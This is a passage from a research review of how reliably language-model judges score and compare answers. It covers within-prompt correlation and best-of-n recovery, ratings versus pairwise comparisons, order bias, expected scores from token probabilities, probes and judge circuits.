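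*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against the mixture account. The researchers asked five models which of two acts was morally worse and read the probability of each answer. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking in the weak sense, but only 13 fitted any mixture of rankings. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which might have made their choices less coherent. The two studies don't strictly conflict, since a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly.

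Wasson and colleagues also show that averaging can hide inconsistency. When they averaged each model's probabilities over 12 sets, which differed in the severity of the acts or the order of the options, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent moral ranking. For three of those four, the ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

### From prices to answer quality

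Ford and colleagues studied purchases, and the size of their errors may not carry over to judgments of answers. Their test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same at every price. A person on a tight budget might sensibly treat an extra $100 differently on a $100 room and a $1,000 one, so some of the inconsistency for hotels could be reasonable. Quality ratings don't have this complication, but their units are vaguer and their scales have limits, so there is little reason to expect them to add up better. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers were able to price the differences between chatbot replies, so researchers could test whether the errors carry over by asking for prices on answers.

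The lack of a human comparison group is a more serious gap. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces comparisons of people's choices and valuations back to the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein's work on "preference reversals". In these experiments, a person might choose a sure $14 over an even chance of winning $30, then say that the gamble is worth more than $14. Ford and colleagues asked the models what a particular person would pay, so a model that predicted people's answers perfectly could still fail their tests. They suggest asking people the same questions to find out whether models are less consistent than people.

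An inconsistent judge can still produce a good ranking. In Brocai and Becker's study, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs when the two school texts swapped places, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the rankings built from their verdicts matched teachers' judgments about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Most of the unstable verdicts concerned texts of similar difficulty, where a mistake has little effect on the overall ranking. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the accuracy of the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on pairs that were far apart, but only 0.56 with consistency on all pairs, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few cases. These results are reassuring for anyone who needs only a ranking, but they don't make the amounts usable as reward margins.

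Consistency also would not show that a judge is accurate. *CritLens* used an algorithm that adjusted the numbers to make all 117 of its sets of ratios acceptably consistent, but this added no information about what mattered to anyone. Qian and colleagues warn that judges can be consistent and still share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. A judge that gave one point for every hundred words would pass every test in this section. Its margins would add up perfectly, its separate ratings would match its direct comparisons, and more sampling would never reveal the mistake. Finding it would require evidence from outside the judge, such as readers' choices or answers known to be correct.

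## Do rating gaps pick the better answer to the same prompt?

Researchers can check a judge with best-of-n selection by looking up the reference label of the answer it rated highest. Selection requires only the right order within each prompt, but a judge's correlation with reference labels across a whole dataset, the usual evidence of its quality, is a poor guide to how well it will choose.

### Two kinds of agreement

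Suppose a judge rates two answers to an easy prompt and two answers to a hard one.

| Prompt | Answer | Reference label | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 90 | 80 |
| Easy | B | 80 | 90 |
| Hard | C | 30 | 20 |
| Hard | D | 20 | 30 |

The correlation between ratings and labels is 0.95, yet the judge rates the worse answer higher for both prompts. The correlation is high only because the judge gives the easy prompt's answers higher ratings.

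Landesberg separates the two kinds of agreement by splitting every score into a prompt average and a deviation from it:

score = average for the prompt + deviation of this answer

The covariance, which is the numerator of the correlation, splits the same way. In the example, the prompt averages are 85 and 25 for both the judge and the labels, which contributes 900 to the covariance. The judge's scores and the labels always deviate from these averages by 5 points in opposite directions, which contributes −25. Dividing the total of 875 by the variance of 925 gives an overall correlation of 0.95. The within-prompt correlation uses only the deviations and is −1 here.

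Best-of-n selection depends entirely on the deviations, since all the candidates share the same prompt average.

### Choosing among four answers

Landesberg's main experiment used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, with four candidate answers to each. Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of the answers, two with identical instructions and one with different instructions, and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters wrote the fourth. The judge, which the paper names as GPT-5, gave whole-number ratings from 0 to 100.

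The ratings correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the labels and 74% of the variation in the ratings, so the overall correlation mostly reflected those differences.

To measure what this means for selection, Landesberg computed *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge achieves:

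recovery = (label of judge's choice − label of random choice) / (label of best answer − label of random choice)

with each label averaged over prompts. If four answers have labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74, so the most anyone can gain is 0.16. A judge that picks the second-best answer does slightly worse than chance, because the other three answers are nearly equal and it has missed the one that stands out.

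In the experiment, recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, and 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, compared with 16.1% in the reference labels. When the ratings differed, the higher-rated answer was the better one 67.6% of the time.

These candidates were hard to tell apart because half of them came from the same model with the same instructions. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad fifth answer, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four. A test set with many obvious failures can therefore make a judge look much better at choosing among serious candidates than it is.

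Five other judges rated answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tie rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

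The share of the possible gain recovered stays close to the within-prompt correlation between ratings and labels, as a simple model predicts. Suppose ratings and labels follow bell curves within each prompt and never tie, with a correlation of 0.4. An answer rated one standard deviation above its prompt's mean will, on average, have a label 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the top-rated answer yields 40% of the possible gain. The tie rate predicts recovery less well. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B gave tied ratings about equally often, but Claude recovered more than twice as much.

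Results on other datasets varied widely. On 512 mathematics problems, where the label was whether an answer was correct, the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, and recovery was 30%. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, recovery reached 86.7%. A pilot came closest to how developers use best-of-n selection, because one model wrote all four answers. Its overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the exact recovery figure is unreliable.

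### Is a larger gap more trustworthy?

In the main experiment, the gap between a judge's top two ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with whether its choice was right. A judge with a clear favorite was therefore little more likely to be right than one whose top two ratings were close.

Landesberg also simulated a system that looks up the reference labels for a quarter of the prompts and uses the judge's choice for the rest. Looking up the prompts with the smallest rating gaps gave an average label of 0.796, against 0.795 for random prompts. The best possible selection would have given 0.834. But this was a weak test of gap size, because the top rating was tied 99% of the time in a 500-prompt sample, leaving few gaps to examine. Disagreement among five repeated ratings of the same answer was a better guide to where a lookup would help, with a correlation of 0.26.

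The rating gaps were also far too small. When one answer's label was 10 points higher than another's for the same prompt, its rating was on average only 1.8 points higher. Noise in the labels would make this shortfall look larger than it is. Multiplying every rating gap by five or six would not fix it, because most of the gaps were zero.

### Asking for a comparison instead

A tie can mean that the judge can't tell two answers apart, or that its ratings are too coarse to show a difference it can detect. To find out which, Landesberg showed the judge both answers from each of 7,000 pairs and asked it to choose A, B or a tie, allowing ties only for truly indistinguishable answers.

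| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Right, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The ratings tied on 3,662 pairs whose labels differed. When the judge compared the two answers, it reached a verdict on 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so it seems able to detect many differences that the ratings don't show. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raises the scores in both columns.

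Breaking ties by averaging five ratings of each answer, a rough substitute for the expected score, helped much less. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

In a stricter test with small samples, ratings did better than comparisons, reversing the earlier result. Landesberg had judges choose among four answers either by rating each one or by comparing all six pairs. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on 100 prompts, ratings recovered 26.2% of the possible gain and comparisons recovered 12.3%. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, ratings recovered 79.8% and comparisons 68.6%. Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

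GPT-5's ratings recovered 79.8% of the possible gain here and 21.0% in the main experiment, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

### Whose scores were they?

The main experiment's data may explain the discrepancy. Its reference labels came with an existing dataset, which Landesberg used unchanged, and they may not be the human votes that Chatbot Arena collects. *Causal Judge Evaluation*, an earlier paper by Landesberg and Narayan (2025), describes a benchmark with matching prompts and the same five sources of answers. That benchmark uses scores from GPT-5 as reference labels and GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, as the judge.

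The later paper names the same dated version of GPT-5 as its judge, run at a temperature of 0. According to Landesberg and Narayan, that setting was not available for this version. Neither paper explains the difference.

The main ratings seem more likely to have come from GPT-4.1-nano than from GPT-5. In a separate test against labels from GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano's correlations were 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, almost the same as in the main experiment, though its recovery was only 2%. If GPT-5 had produced both the main ratings and the labels, its ratings would have a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27 with its own labels, while GPT-5.2 reached 0.70 against the same labels.

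If this inference is right, the jump from 21.1% to 61.2% came partly or wholly from replacing a small model's ratings with comparisons by a large model that had also supplied the labels. The stricter test compares the formats more fairly because it used one model for both. But it has its own bias, since GPT-5's ratings had to match labels that were themselves GPT-5 ratings.

Noise in the labels also makes the judges look worse within prompts than they are. Landesberg and Narayan got each label by having GPT-5 score the answer once at a temperature of 1. If half of the within-prompt variance in the labels were noise, a perfect judge would reach a within-prompt correlation of only about 0.7, but its overall correlation would be above 0.9. The mathematics test avoids this problem because its labels record correctness, and recovery there was still only 30%.

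*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalyzes a public sample from the earlier benchmark and also lists GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the source of the labels. In that sample, 61% of the judge's ratings were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When two answers had different ratings, the judge rated the better one higher 73.6% of the time, so Sood argues that judges are better at comparing answers than at measuring them. But the two answers in each pair responded to different prompts, so the figure reflects between-prompt agreement, which doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt.

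Sood's sample also had 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt. The judge gave both answers the same rating in 23 pairs and rated the better answer higher in 22 of the other 26 (84.6%). Of those 26 pairs, 18 included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and the judge got all 18 right. It got four of the remaining eight right, which is no better than guessing, but eight pairs are too few to show that it can't tell which of two serious answers is better.

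### When ratings beat comparisons

Human preferences provide a reference that doesn't come from another model. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten judges on about 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets of human choices. One contained summaries of Reddit posts, and the other two contained chatbot answers that people had compared for helpfulness or harmlessness.

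For the ratings, each judge saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 10, with randomness turned off. He and colleagues counted the higher-scoring answer as the judge's preference. For the comparisons, the judge saw both answers and had to output 1 or 2, with no option for a tie. He and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the two rates of agreement with people.

Ratings agreed with people more often than comparisons did in all 28 combinations of judge and dataset with available results. When Llama 3.1 405B judged summaries, its ratings agreed with people 79.32% of the time and its comparisons 72.76%. The table shows four of the judges.

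| Judge | Summaries: ratings / comparisons | Helpfulness: ratings / comparisons | Harmlessness: ratings / comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.3% / 72.8% | 74.3% / 68.1% | 81.6% / 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | 76.1% / 72.9% | 73.8% / 73.7% | 79.1% / 55.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 75.0% / 71.4% | 73.3% / 71.2% | 73.9% / 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% / 64.6% | 68.1% / 67.0% | 70.1% / 63.5% |

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, that raw agreement percentages like these overstate how well a judge can tell better answers from worse ones, because they don't correct for chance. Random guessing would match people's choices on half of these pairs, so Llama's 79.32% is 59% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, and its 72.76% is 46% of the way.

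The largest differences were on harmlessness and may come from a flaw in the comparison prompt. The judge had to choose the more harmful answer but then fill in a blank for the "Preferred Response". A judge could reasonably name either answer, which might explain why GPT-4 did little better than guessing.

Ties are a more general problem, because two answers can easily get the same score on a ten-point scale. He and colleagues don't say how they counted such pairs. If they left ties out, the 79.32% covers only the pairs that Llama scored differently, while the 72.76% for comparisons covers all pairs. Counting each tie as half right would then put comparisons ahead if more than 22% of the pairs had tied. That rate is realistic, since all five judges in Landesberg's 500-prompt sample gave ties more often than that, even on a scale from 0 to 100. If He and colleagues instead counted ties as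 errors, the 79.32% understates how well the ratings did.

Comparisons were less accurate because the order of the answers affected the judges' choices. Averaged over the judges and datasets, the judges agreed with people 69.30% of the time when the answer people preferred came second and 63.03% when it came first. The effect was largest for Llama 3.1 70B on summaries, where the rates were 93.80% and 27.53%. It usually chose the second summary, regardless of which one people preferred.

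Averaging the two orders understates how accurate such a judge is when its verdict survives the swap. If both of Llama's figures come from the same pairs, it was right in both orders on at least 21% of pairs and wrong in both on at most 6%. Keeping only the verdicts that survived the swap would therefore give an accuracy of at least 82%, but on no more than about a third of the pairs. Leaving out tied ratings is similarly selective, so comparing the remaining ratings with order-averaged verdicts is not a like-for-like test.

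### The training method

He and colleagues used ratings because their training method needs a number for each answer. The model in training writes four answers to a prompt, and a judge rates them. The *advantage* of an answer is its rating minus the average rating of the four. The model then learns to imitate its own answers, weighting each one by an amount that grows exponentially with its advantage. An additional factor discourages drift from the original model and from the version that wrote the answers.

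Qwen2 7B was trained with ratings from Qwen2 72B, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its answers with those of the starting model. On summaries, the trained model won 98.3% of the time, while the best of three methods that learned from the judge's comparisons won 78.5%. The gap between training on ratings and training on comparisons was much smaller for helpfulness (92.7% against 90.9%) and harmlessness (85.8% against 84.9%).

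This doesn't show that ratings make better training data, because the methods differed in more than their labels. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, used the same ratings but won 65.9% of the time on summaries and 72.9% on helpfulness, less often than all three comparison-based methods. He and colleagues say they struggled to find good settings for PPO.

The method also made little use of the size of the rating gaps. With the reported settings, and ignoring the factor for drift, the weight on an answer is e^(20a), capped at 20, where a is the answer's advantage in standard deviations. An answer only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, and one equally far below average gets a weight of 0.05. In effect, the model learned to imitate above-average answers, and the rest had almost no influence. Badly uneven steps on a judge's scale would therefore have changed the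 result little, as long as the judge rated the right answers above average.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study counts ties. In Landesberg's recovery figures, every tie counts against the ratings, because the system must then choose at random. In the figures from He et al., ties may not count against the ratings at all. But ties can't explain all of the disagreement, because Landesberg's comparisons were also more accurate than the ratings after excluding each method's own ties, at 81.1% against 75.2%. Those percentages cover different pairs, so they are only roughly comparable.

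Each study also seems to have put the losing format at a disadvantage. Landesberg may have used a weaker model for the ratings than for the comparisons. The comparisons in He et al. came from models released in 2023 and 2024, some of which had severe order effects, and one of the three comparison prompts contradicted itself. One study also used GPT-5's scores as its reference, while the other used human choices.

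The results fit the view that when a capable judge gives two answers different ratings, the higher-rated one is usually better, and that direct comparisons are not reliably more accurate on such pairs. The main advantage of comparisons would then be that they also produce a verdict when the ratings tie. How useful those extra verdicts are depends on how well the judge handles close pairs, and in Landesberg's test with GPT-4.1-mini they apparently did more harm than good.

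### Which format is more open to bias

Order effects within a pair can occur only when a model compares two answers, and their direction is too unpredictable to correct with one rule. A study by He and colleagues found an overall preference for the second answer, but on summaries, Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B agreed with people more often when the answer people preferred came first.

The evidence on other biases is thinner. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong et al., 2025), which Landesberg and Sood both cite, argues that comparisons can amplify a judge's existing biases relative to ratings, possibly because differences in length or formatting stand out more when the judge sees both answers together than when it rates each one alone.

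Ratings can still have biases that affect selection, such as a bonus for long answers. The evidence for such a bonus in the Arena data is mixed. Landesberg and Narayan found that accounting for answer length raised their accuracy in ranking pairs of the five systems from 91.8% to 94.4%. The later paper found no systematic effect of length on the judge's errors.

A judge may also overrate its own work. Landesberg and Narayan found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of its own answers to programming problems, after conversion to the scale of the reference labels, were on average 6.5 points out of 100 too high. This doesn't affect the choice if the judge wrote all the candidates and overrates them all equally, but if it wrote only one, an error of that size could easily change which answer wins.

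## What the model's probabilities and activations contain

Before a judge model writes a rating, it uses thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, to compute a probability for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. The written rating shows only which token was chosen. If two answers both get an 8, their probabilities and activations may still differ, and researchers might be able to use that difference to estimate the oracle reward better than written ratings do.

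### Expected scores

Suppose a judge is about to rate answer A and gives a probability of 0.6 to an 8, 0.3 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 9. If it writes the most likely number, the rating is 8. The expected score is

0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 9 = 7.8

For answer B, the judge also gives a probability of 0.6 to an 8, but 0.1 to a 7 and 0.3 to a 9, so the expected score is 8.2. The written ratings are tied, but B's expected score is 0.4 higher.

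Averaging over a model's possible scores is about as old as LLM judging. In a social media post in March 2023, goodside (2023) recommended averaging GPT-3.5's five most likely scores to break ties, and noted that sampling a single score discards information. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) count G-Eval, also from 2023, among the early works that noted the benefits of averaging but did not compare it with ordinary ratings.

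The calculation can go wrong without warning. It works only if each score is a single token, as goodside pointed out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 72B wrote scores up to 100 one digit at a time, so a program that read only the first token would have read an 85 as an 8. If the judge reasons before scoring, the program also has to find the right digit, because the reasoning may contain others, as in "Step 2". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) handled this by searching for the word "Score" first. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the same study assigned a tiny fixed probability to any rating missing from the list.

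The expected score is often close to the written one. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), models rated general statements like "birds fly", and the two scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and question. That task did not involve answer quality, but the result suggests that the written number usually keeps most of the information.

### What averaging adds

Wang and colleagues compared the expected value of a judge's output with its most likely output, using pairs of answers where the better one was known. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models, mostly with ratings from 1 to 9. The pairs came from the original RewardBench and from the part of MT-Bench where all human voters agreed. The expected value did better in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered separate ratings, joint ratings and direct verdicts.

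For separate ratings on RewardBench without prior reasoning, using expected scores instead of written ratings raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%, counting a tie as half right. Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's written ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected score favored the better answer 72% of the time. Replacing a coin flip with 72% accuracy on 17% of pairs adds 3.7 points, almost all of the 4-point gain. The same calculation for Llama accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points. When the written ratings differed, the expected scores were almost exactly as accurate as the written ratings. The probabilities thus contain a real preference that is missing from the written digit, but using them rarely corrects a wrong digit.

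Asking the model to write a score on a finer scale is a poor substitute for computing the expected score from its probabilities. When Wang and colleagues widened the scale to 1–99, the tie rate of Llama's written ratings fell from 35% to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%. GPT-4o strongly favors round numbers. In one test on this scale, it gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 and 0.002 to each adjacent number. GPT-4o's expected scores on the same scale, rounded to the nearest whole number, tied on only 3% of pairs.

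Probabilities also help when a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers, because they can show how strong each preference is. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other. The two verdicts cancel out, but the average probability is 65%, which favors A. In a test that let Llama 3.1 8B declare ties, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

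### Reasoning before scoring

Many prompts tell the judge to explain its assessment before giving a score, which makes the score's probabilities much less informative. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's possible ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Once a judge has written that an answer is accurate but lacks detail, that explanation almost determines the score. The remaining uncertainty is about which explanation the judge would write, and a single run doesn't reveal the alternatives.

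Removing the explanation raised the accuracy of expected scores on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for written ratings. Nearly all of the 6.5-point gain came from the three small judges. GPT-4o's expected scores gained only 0.6 points on RewardBench and lost 0.4 on MT-Bench. But small judges needed the explanation when they gave direct verdicts. Without it, Prometheus 2 7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

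Wang and colleagues tested only brief explanations and one prompt for each format, so their results are weak evidence about newer models that reason at length before answering. They also did not test averaging over many explanations, which might recover the lost spread.

### The probability of "yes" and linear probes

Girrbach and colleagues compared expected scores with two other signals. One comes from asking the judge whether an answer is good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses a version that ignores all other tokens:

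score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Answers with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 would both get a written "yes", so the written verdict discards most of the ranking information.

The other signal comes from a *linear probe*, a small classifier trained on the judge's activations just before it writes its rating. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, leaving the judge unchanged. Girrbach and colleagues trained their probes on answers labeled good or bad. One version used GPT-4's preferences as labels, and another treated strong models' answers as good and weak models' answers as bad.

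The first figure in each cell of the table is the average accuracy in choosing the better of two answers, across ten datasets. The second is the average correlation with reference ratings from people or GPT-4, across up to seven datasets. The probes shown are those trained on GPT-4's preferences.

| Judge | Written 1–10 rating | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
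| Selene 70B | 78% / 0.63 | 82% / 0.64 | 74% / 0.52 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% / 0.61 | 80% / 0.60 | 75% / 0.53 | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% / 0.59 | 80% / 0.59 | 76% / 0.52 | 80% / 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76% / 0.62 | 71% / 0.52 | 80% / 0.61 | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 75% / 0.55 | 57% / 0.16 | 80% / 0.52 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% / 0.53 | 64% / 0.29 | 78% / 0.46 | 78% / 0.48 |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% / 0.36 | 0% / – | 7% / 0.03 | 73% / 0.40 |

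For the first three judges, expected scores improved the ordering by 4 to 6 points but barely changed the correlation with reference ratings. This pattern is consistent with expected scores mainly breaking ties, since a difference of a few tenths can decide a tie without bringing the scores much closer to the reference ratings.

However, the comparison changes the prompt as well as the scoring method. The prompts for written ratings asked for detailed feedback first, while those for expected scores asked for only the number. The ten-point prompt printed in the paper's appendix describes ten levels but asks for a whole number from 1 to 5. This may be a copying error, since the judges often gave scores above 8.

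Expected scores failed badly for the three Qwen models. Girrbach and colleagues blame poorly calibrated probabilities, but the cause may be how the models tokenize numbers. The scale went up to 10, and Qwen models split 10 into two tokens, a 1 and then a 0. A program that reads only the first token would count the probability of a 10 as the probability of a 1, and so give some of the best answers the worst scores. Llama and Phi-4 have a single token for 10, and Selene is built on Llama. This would also explain a result from another test, in which judges ranked 22 models' answers to the same prompt. Qwen3 14B's written ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with GPT-5-mini's rankings, while its expected scores had a correlation of −0.15. Using expected scores instead of written ratings raised Llama's correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 and Selene's from 0.40 to 0.48.

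The probability of "yes" worked for the Qwen models, but it was usually close to 0 or 1, which lowered its correlation with graded ratings. Prometheus didn't follow the prompts for either probability method, and without the format it was trained on, only a probe could get a useful signal from it. But probes need training data, and their quality varied considerably from one training run to another.

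### What a successful probe proves

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested on 50 open models whether a probe that beats the judge's own verdict shows that the judge had represented the right answer but did not output it. The main dataset was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders, while probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%.

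Surface features such as answer length explain much of that gap. On this dataset, always picking the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time, and a probe can learn that rule from its training labels. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, accuracy fell to 68.6%. That is still well above the 50.7% they got with shuffled labels, so the activations contain some information beyond those features.

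The probes' advantage was also largest on benchmarks where length reveals the correct answer. On three of the benchmarks where it doesn't, the probes did about as well as the order-averaged verdicts.

| Benchmark | Verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 58.2% | 55.5% |

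Reading the activations gave no advantage on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. This is some evidence against a hidden reward behind pointwise ratings.

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that someone can decode a preference from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict. They provide evidence for the first two but not the third. A probe trained on human labels can find patterns that the judge does not use in its evaluation. After all, the text of the two answers also contains the information needed to choose between them.

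### Tracing a judgment through the model

Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such conflicts inside five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models judged grammar, logical consistency, similarity of meaning, the sentiment of Yelp reviews, and the quality of chatbot answers from RewardBench.

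The researchers started with pairs of prompts that differed only in the item to be judged, such as a five-star and a one-star review. They wanted to find the internal connections that produce the difference in the model's expected score between the two prompts. These connections link the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and its MLP layers, which process information at each position. Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections on the grammar task, too many to test individually. So the researchers estimated each connection's effect by multiplying the change in its signal between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the expected score to that signal.

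The researchers checked these estimates by running the model on one prompt and copying in the most important signals from the other. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, copying at most 200 connections reproduced nearly all of the difference in expected score.

They then repeated the search with yes-or-no questions or other verbal labels instead of ratings. They call the connections important for both formats the *Latent Evaluator*. Those important for only one are *Task Formatters*, which turn the judgment into a number or a word. On the grammar task, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analyzed in Gemma 3 12B served both formats, 9 served only ratings, and 5 served only the yes-or-no question.

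### What removing and moving the shared part does

If the shared part specializes in judging, removing it should damage judgment more than knowledge. When Feldhus and colleagues set the shared part's components to zero in Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 78% to 48%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components reduced accuracy to 20%. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy was 18% after removing the shared part and 56% after removing random components, so judging and knowledge appear to overlap in that model. In Gemma 3 27B, neither removal had much effect on knowledge.

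The evidence that judgment collapses comes from a different intervention. The researchers replaced signals with those from the opposite prompt, instead of setting them to zero, and ratings broke down once enough had been replaced. This supports the view that the shared connections carry the judgment, but it doesn't show that the model can't judge without those connections, because the replacement signals carried a contrary judgment.

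In the most direct test, Feldhus and colleagues recorded the shared part's activations while a model was giving a high rating, then inserted them while it was answering a yes-or-no question about a bad item. If both formats use the same evaluation, the answer should change to "yes". In Qwen2.5 7B, it changed on every RewardBench pair and on at least 99% of pairs in three other tasks. But on RewardBench, the rate was only 41% for Qwen2.5 14B and between 5% and 22% for the other three models, each tested on 26 or fewer pairs. The researchers attribute the failures to formatters not responding to the inserted pattern, but acknowledge that the pattern itself might be specific to one format. The evidence that a stable judgment passes through an unreliable output stage is therefore convincing for Qwen2.5 7B but tentative for the other four models.

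A gentler intervention worked in more cases. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between good and bad items to get a single direction in activation space, then added a multiple of it to the model's activations while it rated something else. Adding a direction computed from grammatical and ungrammatical sentences raised Qwen2.5 7B's average rating of chatbot answers to 4.99 out of 5. This suggests that the model has a general signal that runs smoothly from low ratings to high ones. But a signal that represents both good grammar and a helpful answer may be closer to general approval than to a measure of quality.

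### Four signals against human labels

Feldhus and colleagues also compared four ways of reading a judge: the written rating, the expected score, a probe trained on human labels, and a single internal direction found without human labels. These are the rank correlations with human labels, averaged here over the five models.

| Signal | Similarity of sentences | Yelp reviews | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
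| Written rating | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Expected score | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Trained probe | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Internal direction | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

Across the individual models, the correlations range from 0.71 to 0.92 for similarity and sentiment, but from 0.24 to 0.54 for RewardBench, the only one of the three tasks that concerns the quality of chatbot answers. A good result on restaurant reviews is therefore no evidence that a signal can serve as a reward.

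The RewardBench figures somewhat understate how well the judges choose between answers. RewardBench marks each answer only as chosen or rejected, so even a perfect continuous score would have a rank correlation of about 0.87 with its labels. A correlation of 0.40 means that a randomly selected chosen answer outscores a randomly selected rejected one about 73% of the time. Those two answers usually respond to different prompts, and judges may do better when both respond to the same prompt.

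The RewardBench results are more telling because the four signals differ so little. If these judges had computed an accurate evaluation but failed to express it in the written rating, the internal signals should have done much better than that rating. The expected score did only 0.01 better, and the probe did slightly worse, perhaps because it was trained on few examples. For models of this size, the main limit on judging chatbot answers seems to be the accuracy of the internal evaluation.

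### A finer score on the same uneven scale

Expected scores treat the steps between ratings as equal, but a continuous signal need not be an interval scale. If the steps are unequal, expected scores can put two answers in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is certain that answer A deserves an 8, but gives answer B a 45% chance of a 7 and a 55% chance of a 9. B's expected score is 8.1, so B ranks higher. But if ratings of 7, 8 and 9 correspond to oracle rewards of 3, 5 and 6, A's reward is 5 and B's expected reward is 4.65.

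Wang and colleagues acknowledge that taking an average assumes a linear scale. They also tested a method that doesn't, which compares answers A and B by how often a rating drawn at random from A's probabilities would beat one drawn from B's. With GPT-4o on RewardBench, this method was 87.8% accurate, against 88.0% for expected scores. Since a method that ignores the size of the steps between ratings orders answers about as well, the accuracy of expected scores is no evidence that the steps are even.

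Girrbach and colleagues argue that continuous scores solve the calibration problem because anyone can shift and rescale them. That can correct a judge that is too generous or uses too little of the scale, but it can't fix uneven steps between scores. The other signals have their own units. The probability of "yes" estimates whether an answer is good enough, so it does little to separate two answers that both clearly are. A probe trained on good and bad examples measures how easy it is to tell which group an answer belongs to, and a difference that is easy to detect can be a small difference in quality, as with the misspelled essay.

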